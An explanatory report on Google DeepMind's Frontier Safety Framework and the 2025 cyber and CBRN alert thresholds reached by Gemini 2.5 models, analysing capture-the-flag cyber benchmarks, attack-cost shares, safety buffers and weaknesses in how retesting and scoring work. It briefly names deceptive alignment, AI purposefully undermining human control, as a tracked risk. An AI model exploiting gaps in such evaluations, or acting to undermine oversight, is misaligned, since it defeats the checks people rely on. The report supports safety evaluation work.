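# Gemini models and Google's early-warning thresholds for cyber and CBRN uplift in 2025

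## Google's capability thresholds and the alerts of 2025

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, develops and tests the Gemini family of large AI models. Since 2024 it has had a written procedure for checking whether the strongest of these models could help someone do very serious harm, such as disabling critical infrastructure or making a biological weapon. The procedure includes early-warning levels, which two Gemini models reached in 2025. In the spring, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the warning level for help with cyberattacks. In the summer, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a variant that tests several hypotheses in parallel before it answers, met that level too and also reached the one for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

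Google disclosed both alerts in model cards, the documents in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. The 9 May edition of the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) reports the cyber alert, and the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), published on 1 August, reports the CBRN alert. Google released both models. It concluded that neither had reached the level it treats as critical for cyberattacks. It could not draw the same conclusion about Deep Think for CBRN weapons at launch, and did so only later in the year.

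### Critical levels and the warnings below them

Google DeepMind calls the procedure the Frontier Safety Framework, where "frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day. The company lists four versions, dated 17 May 2024, 4 February 2025, 22 September 2025 and 17 April 2026. Both alerts fell under the second, *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), so their meaning depends on its definitions. Google DeepMind wrote these rules for itself, describes them as exploratory, and says its adherence may depend on whether other developers adopt something similar.

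Version 2 covers four kinds of risk: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, models that could speed up AI development to a destabilising degree (machine learning research), and AI systems that purposefully undermine human control (deceptive alignment). For each, Google DeepMind defines one or more critical capability levels (CCLs), at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. To set a CCL, the laboratory identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause such harm and the minimal set of abilities it would need to do so.

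This definition describes what a model could do for a determined user "without safeguards", so a model can reach a CCL and still be fit for release if its safeguards are good enough. Google DeepMind says it chose the levels conservatively and that it is unclear how far they would translate into real-world harm. Reaching a CCL is a reason for heightened protection, but it does not mean that the model will cause harm.

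Google tests how close a model is to a CCL with what it calls early warning evaluations. It sets an alert threshold for these tests in advance, below the CCL, and reaching it signals that a model may reach the CCL before the next round of testing. The gap between the alert threshold and the CCL is the safety buffer. An alert is therefore partly a warning about future models. When Google reported the cyber alert for Gemini 2.5 Pro, it explained that further revisions over the next few months could produce a model that reaches the CCL.

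After an alert, Google DeepMind has committed to assess how close the model is to the CCL, analyse the risk, and draw up a response plan for one of the company's governance bodies to review and approve. The plan's contents are largely open. More testing may be enough if the model is still far from the CCL, but the plan may pause release or even further development if the available safeguards look inadequate.

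When a model reaches a misuse CCL, Google must produce a safety case, which is a structured and reviewable argument that the risk has been reduced enough. A governance body must find the safety case adequate before the model becomes generally available. "Generally available" means released to the public for production use, without significant restrictions on who may use the model or how, so a preview or restricted release could be exempt from this requirement. Google DeepMind also recommends a minimum level of protection against theft of the model's weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model, because someone who steals them can remove the safeguards.

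### What the two uplift levels require

Both alerts concern uplift, which is how much a model increases what a person can do compared with a stated baseline without it. Uplift depends as much on the baseline as on the model. A chatbot that gathers scattered laboratory instructions into one clear answer gives a good deal of uplift to someone who would otherwise have only a library, less to someone with a search engine, and none to someone who already has another chatbot that does the same job. A claim that a model does or does not give "significant uplift" is therefore incomplete unless it states the baseline.

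Under version 2, a model reaches Cyber Uplift Level 1 if it can give attackers significant help with high-impact attacks, with "overall cost/resource reductions of an order of magnitude or more". That means at least a tenfold reduction, such as from a million dollars to a hundred thousand. High-impact attacks include stealing or deleting sensitive information from well-defended organisations, disrupting their key systems, and causing large and predictable effects on critical national infrastructure. Google DeepMind assumes the attackers are already fairly well resourced.

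The baseline is the AI technology and tooling of 2024, so whatever an attacker could already save with that year's chatbots and hacking software does not count towards the factor of ten. Because the date is fixed, savings accumulate from one generation of models to the next, and a series of models could reach the threshold even if each is only a little more useful than the last.

A model reaches CBRN Uplift Level 1 if it can "significantly assist a low-resourced actor with dual-use scientific protocols" and thereby substantially increase that actor's ability to cause a mass casualty event. Dual-use protocols are procedures with legitimate scientific uses that could also help make a weapon. Google DeepMind's example of such an event involves a self-replicating agent, one that spreads by itself as a pathogen does. The increase is measured against what the same actor could do without any generative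 AI, so the baseline includes search engines and textbooks but not earlier chatbots.

Google has not always kept strictly to that comparison. Its main argument for placing Gemini 2.5 Pro below the CBRN level was that the model gave only incremental uplift over open-source search and did not reliably carry a user through the key bottleneck stages of an attack. That argument fits the definition. But Google also pointed out that many of the same outputs were already obtainable from Gemini 2.0, which bears on the CCL only indirectly. If the baseline is a world without generative AI, the help a model gives is no smaller because an older model could give it too. The overlap with Gemini 2.0 is some reassurance if the earlier judgement on that model was sound. It also helps in estimating how much risk one further release adds, which is a separate question from whether the model reaches the CCL.

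The CBRN level also has no counterpart to the cyber level's factor of ten. Experts have to judge what counts as "significantly" and "substantial", and estimate how far a poorly equipped person would get in a long process that nobody can ethically test from end to end. The cyber level isn't easy to measure either, since hacking exercises are only a proxy for the cost of a real operation, but it at least gives evaluators a quantity to estimate. This difference may partly explain why Google could reach a verdict on cyber uplift in August 2025 but not on CBRN.

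Version 2 has a second cyber level, Cyber Autonomy Level 1, which is separate from the uplift level. It covers models that drastically cut the cost of complete attacks on organisations with limited security, for example by fully automating them. People with modest expertise can already carry out such attacks, so the main danger is a large number of cheap attacks. The uplift level covers models that make capable attackers more efficient against well-defended targets, with humans still running the operation.

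A model could give a great deal of uplift while still being well short of autonomy, so Google tests for the two separately. In its autonomous offence suite, the model tries to solve hacking exercises by itself. Poor results are evidence that the model has not reached Cyber Autonomy Level 1, but they cannot rule out Cyber Uplift Level 1, because a human attacker might still get significant help with stages of an attack that the exercises leave out. For uplift, Google relies on a second set of challenges, the key skills benchmark. The 2025 cyber alert was for uplift alone, and Google judged that neither 2.5 Pro nor Deep Think had reached either cyber CCL.

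### What Google disclosed in 2025

The first edition of the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, published on 16 April, did not include the alert. It had no results from the framework's tests, and Google promised a report on dangerous capabilities soon, so the alert became public between then and 9 May. The May edition covers two versions of the model, dated 03-25 and 05-06. The results for Gemini 3 Pro, the company's next major model, are in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025).

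| Model | Published | Document | Cyber Uplift Level 1 | CBRN Uplift Level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (03-25) | 9 May 2025 | Google, updated model card | Alert threshold reached; CCL not reached | Alert threshold not reached; CCL not reached |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (05-06) | 9 May 2025 | Google, same card | Alert carried over from 03-25; CCL not reached on a partial retest | Not retested; Google judged the CCL unlikely |
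| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 August 2025 | Google, model card | Alert threshold still met; CCL not reached | Alert threshold reached; CCL not ruled out at launch |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Google DeepMind, framework report | Alert threshold met; CCL not reached (version 3 definition) | Alert threshold not reached; CCL not reached (version 3 definition) |

For cyber uplift, "CCL not reached" and "alert threshold reached" both held throughout 2025. The two are compatible, because the first means that Google judges the model to lack the critical ability, and the second means that the model is close enough that a successor could have it before the next scheduled tests. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report on the whole model family, gives the same two verdicts for later versions of 2.5 Pro, up to one labelled 06-17.

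The amount of testing behind a "not reached" varies between entries. Google reran some of the cyber tests on the 05-06 version, because a cyber alert was already in effect, and found performance roughly level with 03-25. It ran no new CBRN tests, reasoning that 03-25 had stayed below the CBRN alert threshold and that the safety buffer made it unlikely that a model released so soon afterwards would be at the CCL. The system is supposed to work this way, but the CBRN entry for 05-06 is therefore an inference from 03-25, and is only as reliable as the assumption that abilities grow gradually between tests.

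The third verdict, "cannot rule out the CCL", applies when the evidence does not settle whether the model has the critical ability. Google reached this verdict on Deep Think and CBRN weapons. In the model card's summary of results, the CBRN entry is "More evaluation needed to determine if CCL reached", while the others are "CCL not reached". The card's account of safeguards states more directly that Google could not rule out that Deep Think had reached the level. An alert does not by itself lead to this verdict, since Gemini 2.5 Pro also reached an alert threshold but Google judged it still short of the CCL.

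In practice Google handled a model in this uncertain state much as it would have handled one known to be at the CCL, with extra safeguards and a safety case that its Responsibility and Safety Council, an internal governance body, reviewed before launch. Version 2 of the framework had no separate name for this state, but by November Google DeepMind had introduced the designation "cannot rule out being at the CCL". It gives a model this designation when the available evidence and threat models leave the question open, and applies safeguards accordingly. The designation includes a margin for the limits of the tests, so it can apply to a model that is actually below the CCL.

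Deep Think turned out to be such a model, according to Google, whose November report states that subsequent analysis confirmed the model had not met the CBRN CCL. The table gives the August verdict because it reflects what Google knew on 1 August, when it was deciding whether the safeguards were sufficient to release the model.

The last row is harder to compare with the others because Google rewrote both definitions between Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) drops the factor of ten, the "low-resourced actor" and the separate level for cyber autonomy. Both remaining levels now depend on whether a model's help would lead to additional expected harm at a severe scale. Deep Think reached the CBRN alert in August and Gemini 3 Pro did not in November, but because the definitions had changed, the missing alert does not by itself show that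 the newer model had less knowledge of weapons.

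## How an alert threshold is meant to warn in time

An alert threshold warns in time only if no model can cross the whole safety buffer, from the threshold to the critical capability level (CCL), between one round of tests and the next. In the May 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google reasons that if a model stays below the threshold, the company "can assume" that no model it develops before the next regular tests will reach the CCL.

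It isn't clear how firm the forecast is meant to be. The technical report *Gemini 2.5* calls such models only "unlikely" to reach the CCL, while Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) returns to "can assume". "Unlikely" is easier to defend, because the forecast depends on how fast models improve, which nobody can guarantee.

### The buffer as an inequality

Google does not write the rule as a formula, but it amounts to this:

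CCL − alert threshold ≥ largest gain expected between tests

The left-hand side is the safety buffer. If the inequality holds, a model just below the alert threshold can improve as much as Google expects before the next tests and still be below the CCL.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the CCL is at 100 on some scale of ability and the largest gain Google expects between tests is 30. The alert threshold then has to be at 70 or lower. A model at 68 doesn't trigger an alert, and a gain of 30 puts its successor at 98, just under the CCL. But if the gain is 40, the successor is at 108, and nobody knows until someone tests it. The same gain from 55 would have put the successor at 95, still under the CCL.

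The buffer has to cover the likely underestimate of a model's ability as well as the likely progress between models. If testers did not bring out the model's full ability and measured 68 when its true ability was 75, an ordinary gain of 30 would put its successor at 105.

If gains of 40 points between tests became normal, Google could lower the alert threshold to 60. It could also test twice as often, so that models gained only about 20 points between tests. Version 2 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) allows for both if the rate of progress suggests that the buffer is no longer adequate.

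The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, quantified the buffer. The company aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in "effective compute" and for every three months of progress in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a base model. Effective compute is a single measure that combines model size, the amount of data, computing power and algorithmic progress. Google DeepMind estimated that a sixfold increase meant a model roughly 2 to 2.5 times as large. It intended to design its tests so that a model would trigger the alert before it came within one testing interval of a CCL. The buffer would then be at least that wide, which is the minimum the inequality allows.

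In version 2, Google DeepMind commits to testing its most powerful models "regularly" and to testing any that could show an exceptional increase in capabilities, but it gives neither figure.

### Why Google expects gradual gains

All of this assumes a limit to the gain that Google can sensibly expect. For that premise, the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card cites the company's April 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah et al., 2025). The paper calls it the approximate continuity assumption, meaning that general AI capabilities will improve fairly smoothly and predictably as computation, research effort and data increase, without large jumps relative to those inputs.

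Alert thresholds don't require progress to be perfectly smooth. Sudden improvements are tolerable if they don't take a model from incapable to reliable in one step, are rare enough to deal with at reasonable expense, and are confined to narrow abilities. The less predictable progress is, the wider the safety margin has to be, and at some point adequate protection becomes unaffordable.

Their first reason for expecting continuity is that large jumps are rare where many people are already working hard to improve something. Research splits into many smaller problems, and a breakthrough on one usually leaves the others as bottlenecks. They cite a search through the history of technology by Grace and colleagues (2021), which found several leaps worth more than a century of earlier progress, but they take the evidence to suggest that the base rate of large jumps is low.

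The second reason is that AI performance, when averaged over many tasks, tends to follow computation fairly closely. Gadre and colleagues (2024) predicted the average error across 17 tasks to within one percentage point, from models that used a twentieth of the computation. Owen (2024), whom Shah and colleagues cite, predicted scores on two broad benchmarks across a tenfold increase in computation, but with an error of up to 20 percentage points, which could be a large part of a buffer.

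Progress on single tasks is less regular, and models sometimes show none for a long time before improving abruptly. Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which a model went from chance to above 90% in one step. Two of these were GPT-3 on a set of mathematical word problems and GPT-4 on a task that its designers had chosen to trip up language models. Both jumps came with an increase in training computation of roughly tenfold or more. Some apparent jumps are also artefacts of scoring. If a test gives credit only for a completely correct answer, steady improvement on parts of the answer can look like sudden success. Shah and colleagues concede that this doesn't settle much, because users often need the completely correct answer.

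They also considered specific proposals for how a jump might happen and found most of them weak. They take most seriously the idea of a threshold effect, in which reasoning becomes coherent enough to unlock several abilities at once, but they reply that other technologies have thresholds too and still rarely progress in leaps.

On the whole, this is a reasonable case that general ability improves continuously. It is weaker support for the alert thresholds, because the CCLs concern particular abilities, such as hacking or helping with the hard stages of making a weapon, and these are the kind that jump. Shah and colleagues answer that serious harm requires complex plans, so a model that suddenly improves at one step will be held back by the others. This is persuasive when several steps are beyond the attacker, but it doesn't help much if the model improves at the only step the attacker couldn't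 do.

### What could use up the buffer

A testing schedule based on the calendar can fail even if the assumption is right, because the assumption relates progress to inputs. Shah and colleagues explicitly decline to extend it to calendar time. They think AI systems that automate AI research could increase research effort so quickly that capabilities leap from one month to the next while still following the trend in inputs. The 2024 framework partly allowed for this by spacing tests at sixfold steps in effective compute. A "regular cadence" allows for it only if inputs also grow regularly. Otherwise, Google has to rely on its second trigger, a test whenever it anticipates or sees exceptional progress, which works only if someone notices the progress in time.

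Ability can also rise without a new model. Scaffolding is the software around a model that lets it use tools, plan and check its work, and better scaffolding can make the same model considerably more capable. A laboratory chooses when to improve its own scaffolding, so it can run tests first. Shah and colleagues worry that outsiders could discover a technique that works through ordinary paid access, which would suddenly give many users abilities that no one had tested. In the example, the model at 68 could move to 108 after its release. Google DeepMind tries to reduce this risk by giving models suitable scaffolding during the tests, so that the results already include some of the future gain.

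Extra computation during use has a similar effect. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of solving a hacking challenge on each independent attempt. The chance of at least one success is 18% in 10 attempts, 64% in 50 and 98% in 200. A user with a larger budget therefore gets a more capable system from the same model. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) concludes that a threshold without a stated compute budget is implicitly permissive at higher compute.

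More computation does not always help. In cyber tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google DeepMind found that the Deep Think mode did considerably worse than the ordinary mode after accounting for cost, and showed no higher capability even with a large budget. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds "inference compute", the computation a model uses to answer, to the list of things evaluators should supply during tests, but does not state how much.

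### Which versions Google retests

If a result below the alert threshold covers every model until the next regular tests, the forecast also saves Google from repeating the full set of tests for each revision.

Google had already relied on this method before the first alert. It reports that testing Gemini 2.0 made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach any CCL. Gemini 2.5 Pro then crossed the cyber alert threshold but, in Google's judgement, stayed below the CCL, which is how the buffer is supposed to work. This result is only modest evidence for the method, because Google made both the forecast and the later judgement.

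Google retested the 05-06 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro only for cyber capabilities. The 03-25 version had already crossed the cyber alert threshold, so there was no guarantee that a successor would stay below the cyber CCL. There had been no alert for CBRN weapons, machine learning research or deceptive alignment, so Google relied on the earlier results in those areas.

General benchmarks give some support to treating the two versions as similar. On LiveCodeBench, a test of writing code, the score rose from 70.4% to 75.6%, while on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition it fell from 86.7% to 83.0%. These changes are small, but the benchmarks do not directly measure a model's ability to help with weapons.

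Deep Think also belonged to the Gemini 2.5 family, but Google ran the full set of tests on it because of "exceptional differences" from the 2.5 Pro models it had already tested. On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions, Deep Think scored 34.8% against 21.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

This was the closest the forecast came to failing in 2025. In May, Google expected models developed before the next regular tests to stay below the CBRN CCL, but by August it was unsure whether Deep Think did. Google later concluded that it did, so the forecast held. But Google discovered the uncertainty only because it made an exception and tested Deep Think, and it would have missed it by inferring Deep Think's capabilities from 2.5 Pro.

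Version 3 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) made the rule for retesting more explicit. Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model for its first external deployment. It assesses a later version only if that version has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance, which it looks for with general tests of skills such as coding and reasoning. Under version 3.1, the company must also believe that the increase could materially undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. It may run lighter versions of the early warning evaluations to help decide. Neither version states how large an increase must be to count as material.

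Even a full round of tests can involve some inference, because the version tested may differ from the one released. Google tested Deep Think with a slightly different thinking prompt and serving setup from those of the released version, and believed the differences did not matter. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind ran its full CBRN tests on a "similar earlier version", then made limited checks on the final one and found insufficient reason to repeat the full tests.

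Google DeepMind went further with Gemini 3 Flash, a model based on Gemini 3 Pro. The *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (December 2025) contains no results from frontier safety tests of the model. The company judged it less capable than Gemini 3 Pro, which had reached no CCL, and relied on the earlier results. This inference does not need the continuity assumption or a buffer, because if the new model is weaker, there is no gain in capability to allow for.

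Google DeepMind's inference requires the new model to be weaker in the abilities that matter, and a lower general ranking doesn't guarantee that. This matters most in cyber, where Gemini 3 Pro was already above the alert threshold and so had less margin. The inference is probably right, but a short cyber test like the one Google DeepMind ran on the 05-06 version would have been more convincing than a comparison of general ability.

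### The missing numbers

Google has published its conclusions about whether models reached alert thresholds, but not the test scores that would trigger an alert. No such score appears in any of the four versions of the framework, or in the model cards and reports for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Deep Think, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The figures from 2024 give the width of the buffer in computation and months, not in test scores.

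In some cases there may be no such score. Deep Think's CBRN alert rested mainly on the judgement of expert red-teamers and on the model's general capabilities, and under version 3.1, alert thresholds may draw on expert assessment as well as test results. Google has a good reason to withhold details of its CBRN threat models, but the number of hacking challenges a model must solve to trigger an alert seems less useful to an attacker.

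Without the numbers, an outsider can infer only bounds on the thresholds. On RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks where 1 represents a good human-written solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.73, Gemini 3 Pro 1.04 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 1.27. Google placed all three below its alert threshold for machine learning research. If that threshold is a fixed score, it must be above 1.27. The results would also fit a threshold that Google had raised as its models improved, though there is no evidence that it did so and readers have no way to check.

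An outsider also cannot check the inequality itself, because that requires knowing the time between tests and having the alert threshold, the CCL and the expected gain on a common scale. A model one point below the alert threshold gets the same "not reached" result as a model far below it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that explicit limits on acceptable risk give outsiders a reference point for seeing when a company weakens its standards. Explicit alert thresholds also give outsiders such a reference point.

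Google's description of the buffer has changed. In May 2025, the company wrote that it set alert thresholds "significantly below" the CCLs. In the glossary of version 3.1, Google DeepMind describes them as "marginally earlier" than the CCLs. The buffer may have narrowed, or the company may only have chosen different words for the same distance. Version 3.1 also allows the company to update a threshold that a model has reached.

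## The cyber tests behind the first alert

Google has not disclosed the score that triggers the cyber alert, but it has published how many capture-the-flag challenges its Gemini 2.5 models solved. In these challenges, which are also used in hacking competitions, evaluators hide a piece of text called the flag in a simulated computer system. The model has to find the flag, usually by breaking into the system. It succeeds if it produces the right text, so a program can grade the attempt without human judgment.

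Software passes the model's commands to the simulated system and returns the output, so the model can see the result of each attempt and try again. In the tests that Google describes in the technical report *Gemini 2.5*, the model worked without human help. It could run shell commands and Python scripts, and the software prompted it to think about its plans and adjust them.

In 2025 Google used two suites of these challenges and sorted both by difficulty. An easy challenge is at the level of a college student, a medium one at the level of a graduate student, and a hard one at the level of an experienced cybersecurity professional.

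### The autonomous offence suite

Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind described the older suite in 2024. Its 76 easy challenges come from a collection called InterCode-CTF, which originally supplied 81. Google removed five that needed internet access, which it does not allow in these tests for security reasons. Google wrote the 13 medium challenges itself, and the 13 hard ones come from Hack the Box, a training platform for hackers.

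By mid-2025, this suite could hardly distinguish one model from the next. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved nearly all the easy challenges, most of the medium ones and one hard one. Google concluded in *Gemini 2.5* that the easy and medium challenges had become too easy and the hard ones were still too difficult, so none of them showed much about progress since Gemini 2.0. Google DeepMind had retired the suite by November because it added little to the newer one.

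The suite could not have settled the question of uplift in any case, because it is relevant only to autonomy. To judge how much a model would help a human attacker, Google needed some idea of which parts of an attack require a lot of resources and whether a model can do them.

### What each stage of an attack costs

The second suite comes from *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), a study of attack costs by Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues. They argue that the main cyber risk from advanced AI is a collapse in the cost of work that used to take a lot of time, money or skill. They suggest tracking this cost the way economists track inflation. Economists price a basket of typical goods each year, and security researchers could estimate the price of a basket of typical attacks each time AI improves.

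The researchers analysed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with Google's records of past incidents, and chose seven types of attack, including phishing, malware and denial of service. They divided each type into the seven stages of the "cyberattack chain", a standard model from the defence company Lockheed Martin.

Rodriguez and colleagues surveyed ten offensive security experts from Google to find out which stages of a cyberattack are expensive. They picked thirteen very damaging attacks, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds, and each expert assessed two. For every stage, the expert estimated the working days and direct expenses a Google security expert of median skill would need to repeat it without AI tools. The researchers converted the days into dollars using a salary of $500,000, and called a stage a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the total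 resources for the attack.

| Stage | What the attacker does | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Gathers information about the target | 7 | 19.2% |
| Weaponisation | Prepares the malicious tools | 9 | 35.9% |
| Delivery | Gets the tools to the target | 4 | 8.3% |
| Exploitation | Uses a weakness to gain entry | 4 | 9.8% |
| Installation | Establishes a lasting presence | 2 | 3.2% |
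| Command and control | Directs the compromised systems from outside | 3 | 6.4% |
| Actions on objectives | Steals data, spies or causes disruption | 5 | 17.6% |

These figures are rough. All ten experts worked for one company, and for six of the thirteen attacks, only one expert made an estimate and a second commented on it. A single attack can also change the averages substantially. Without SolarWinds, the share for the last stage falls from 17.6% to 11%. The shares are probably more useful than the dollar amounts, which are based on Google salaries that few attackers pay.

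Even so, the shares give a sense of how demanding Cyber Uplift Level 1 was under version 2 of the Frontier Safety Framework, which asked for a tenfold reduction in cost. If *s* is a stage's share of the total cost and *r* is the fraction of that stage's cost that a model saves, then:

new cost ÷ old cost = 1 − (s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + … + s₇r₇)

For a tenfold reduction, the sum in brackets has to reach 0.9. If a model made weaponisation free and helped with nothing else, the average attack would still cost about 64% of what it did before. If the three most expensive stages were free, about 27% of the cost would remain, which is less than a fourfold reduction. The cost falls below a tenth of the original only when five of the seven stages are free.

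Google did not make this calculation, which treats the average attack as if it were a real one. If one stage accounts for nearly all of an attack's cost, help with that stage alone could make the attack ten times cheaper. But Google DeepMind describes a similar method. It asked experts what each phase of past attacks cost, estimated how much of each phase AI could foreseeably automate, and used the results to interpret its test scores. The tests are meant to show how much a model would reduce costs, on average, for people attempting high-impact attacks.

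The baselines also differ. The survey assumes no AI tools, whereas the CCL measured savings against the AI tools of 2024. If those tools had already cut the cost of an attack from 100 to 80, a tenfold reduction would mean a cost of 8 rather than 10, so the later model would have to do slightly more than the formula implies.

### From bottlenecks to a benchmark

Google identified four key skills from the attacks in the basket: reconnaissance, developing hacking tools, using such tools, and operational security, which means staying hidden during and after an operation. Google called the resulting test suite its "comprehensive benchmark" in May and its "key skills benchmark" from the technical report onwards.

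Rodriguez and colleagues took the challenges from an unpublished library owned by Pattern Labs, an outside company. This matters because models may have seen the solutions to public challenges during training, and would then get credit for remembering them. Some challenges require the model to find and exploit a weakness in one machine or service. Others test whether it can avoid detection, or whether it can reach a broader objective in a simulated network.

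The original set has 50 challenges: 8 easy, 28 medium, 12 hard and 2 very simple "strawman" ones, which check that a model can follow basic instructions. Google's published scores for Gemini 2.5 add up to 48 challenges, so Google presumably left out the two strawman ones.

Rodriguez and colleagues first tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11 of the 50 challenges. It did best on operational security, with a 40% success rate, and worst on exploiting vulnerabilities, at about 6%. It often made small syntax errors, which are damaging in a long task, or got stuck trying minor variations on an approach that had already failed. Rodriguez and colleagues judged that the model could not give attackers any breakthrough capability.

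Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa (2025), in *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI*, drew the same conclusion on 2 April about "present-day AI models" used in isolation. Google disclosed the cyber alert for Gemini 2.5 Pro about five weeks later. The two are consistent, because a model can trigger an alert well before it enables a breakthrough. But the published evidence for the conclusion came from a weaker model than the one Google was already testing or about to test.

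Google treats the benchmark as a proxy for uplift because even partly automating these skills could reduce the resources that a sophisticated attack requires. This reasoning is sensible, though limited, since an attacker can pay for fewer hours of expert labour if a model does some of the work.

However, this proxy can underestimate or overestimate uplift. It can be too low because the model works alone, so the score leaves out any help it could give on tasks it cannot finish. For example, syntax errors were among the most common reasons Gemini 2.0 Flash failed, and an experienced attacker could fix one in seconds. The score can also be too high because each challenge has a clear objective and a simplified target. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which Google DeepMind belongs, identifies this lack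 of ambiguity as one of the main differences between these exercises and a real attack.

A controlled trial would measure uplift more directly by comparing how people do on the same tasks with and without the model. Google reported no such trial for cyber uplift in its accounts of the Gemini 2.5 models.

### The scores

The table has the published results for both suites. Each entry lists the number of easy, medium and hard challenges that the model solved.

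| Model | Source | Key skills (of 8 / 28 / 12) | Autonomous offence suite (of 76 / 13 / 13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (experimental) | Rodriguez and colleagues | 4 / 4 / 1 | Not reported |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (03-25) | Google, May model card | 6 / 11 / 4 | 75 / 10 / 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (05-06) | Google, May model card | 5 / 13 / 4 | Not reported |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June release, 06-05) | *Gemini 2.5*, technical report | 7 / 14 / 6 | 74 / 11 / 1 |
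| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Google, August model card | 6 / 17 / 4 (some challenges harder) | 73 / 13 / 3 |

The 03-25 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro triggered the cyber alert. It solved four hard challenges and eleven medium ones, compared with one and four for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Flash models are lighter than Pro models, which explains some of this gap, so the comparison overstates the progress between generations.

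The changes after that were smaller. The 05-06 version solved one fewer easy challenge and two more medium ones, which Google reasonably called about the same performance. The June release solved half of the hard challenges, and Google described its aptitude for them as surprisingly high. Deep Think solved more medium challenges than any earlier model. It and the June release of 2.5 Pro took slightly different tests, so it is misleading to compare their results on the hard challenges, where Deep Think apparently solved fewer.

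### One success is enough

A challenge counts as solved if the model captures the flag in at least one of its attempts. If the chance of success in a single attempt is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *N* attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If a model has a 2% chance of solving a challenge on each attempt, as in the earlier example, raising *N* from 50 to 100 lifts its chance of solving the challenge from 64% to 87%. On four hard challenges like this, it would solve about 2.5 on average with 50 attempts at each, and about 3.5 with 100. Its score would rise by about one challenge even though the model is the same.

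Counting this way makes sense because the evaluators want to know the most a model can do, and because an attacker can also try again if attempts require few resources and nobody notices the failures. On a well-defended network, though, somebody might notice, and the attacker may not have anything like a flag to confirm which attempt worked.

The method also hides differences in cost. A model with a 2% chance of success needs 50 attempts on average to succeed, and one with a 90% chance needs little more than one, but both get the same credit. This is odd because the method was a proxy for a threshold about cost. Rodriguez and colleagues had said such tests should measure success rates and time to completion, among other things, but Google's accounts of the Gemini 2.5 tests report only how many challenges the models solved.

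If a model fails all 50 attempts at a challenge, its true chance of success on each attempt could still be almost 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After only 10 failures, it could be as high as 26%. Google gave Deep Think 50 attempts at each hard challenge in the newer key skills suite but only 10 at each challenge in the older Hack the Box suite. The ten Hack the Box challenges it failed are therefore weaker evidence of inability than the eight key skills challenges it failed.

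### Changes between the tests

The number of attempts changed over the year. Google gave no figure in the May model card. In the technical report, it listed 30 to 50 attempts per key skills challenge for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 10 to 30 for the other models. Deep Think got 50 attempts at the hard challenges and 32 to 46 at the rest. By November, Google DeepMind listed 100 attempts for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 200 for the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash.

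Google DeepMind says it gave newer models more attempts to get a better signal on difficult tasks where success is unlikely. It cautions against strict comparisons between models, since Gemini 3 Pro also had more tools and higher step limits. The 100 attempts for Gemini 2.5 Pro may be two sets of 50, because in August Google listed 50 attempts each for the 05-06 and 06-05 versions. Pooling two versions would raise the number of solves, just as giving one version more attempts would.

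Before testing Deep Think, Google also made a few of the challenges more realistic, which made them harder and lowered the scores of older models. Deep Think scored 4 out of 12, but it could still be better than the June release, which had scored 6 out of 12 on the earlier set. Google found that Deep Think improved on the 2.5 Pro models on the revised set, though it still struggled with the hard challenges.

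Google DeepMind reported two different scores for the Gemini 2.5 family on the hard challenges. The two model cards list 4 out of 12 for three different models. But in November, when Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro had solved 11, it listed 6 out of 12 for "Gemini 2.5 models". That matches the June release's score in the technical report. If Google DeepMind carried that result forward, it came from the easier set of challenges. If it retested the models on the harder set, the extra attempts may have made up for the added difficulty. Google DeepMind does not explain which happened.

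The software around a model can also affect its score. Google notes that Gemini 1.5 Pro's results on the older suite have improved significantly since the company first reported them, probably because of better post-training and agent software. Some of the apparent progress between models may likewise come from improvements in how Google tests them.

There are only 12 hard challenges, so each is worth about 8 percentage points. A difference of one or two challenges is weak evidence when the attempts, the challenges and the software are all changing. The rise since Gemini 2.0 is large enough to be meaningful despite these problems, and so is the general improvement on medium challenges during 2025. The published totals don't show whether Deep Think was better or worse than the June release at the hardest tasks.

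### From the scores to the verdict

In May, Google concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold but had not reached the CCL, because it still struggled with most of the hard challenges, which Google considered representative of real-world scenarios. When the score on those challenges rose to 6 out of 12, Google kept its conclusion but changed "most" to "many" in the technical report.

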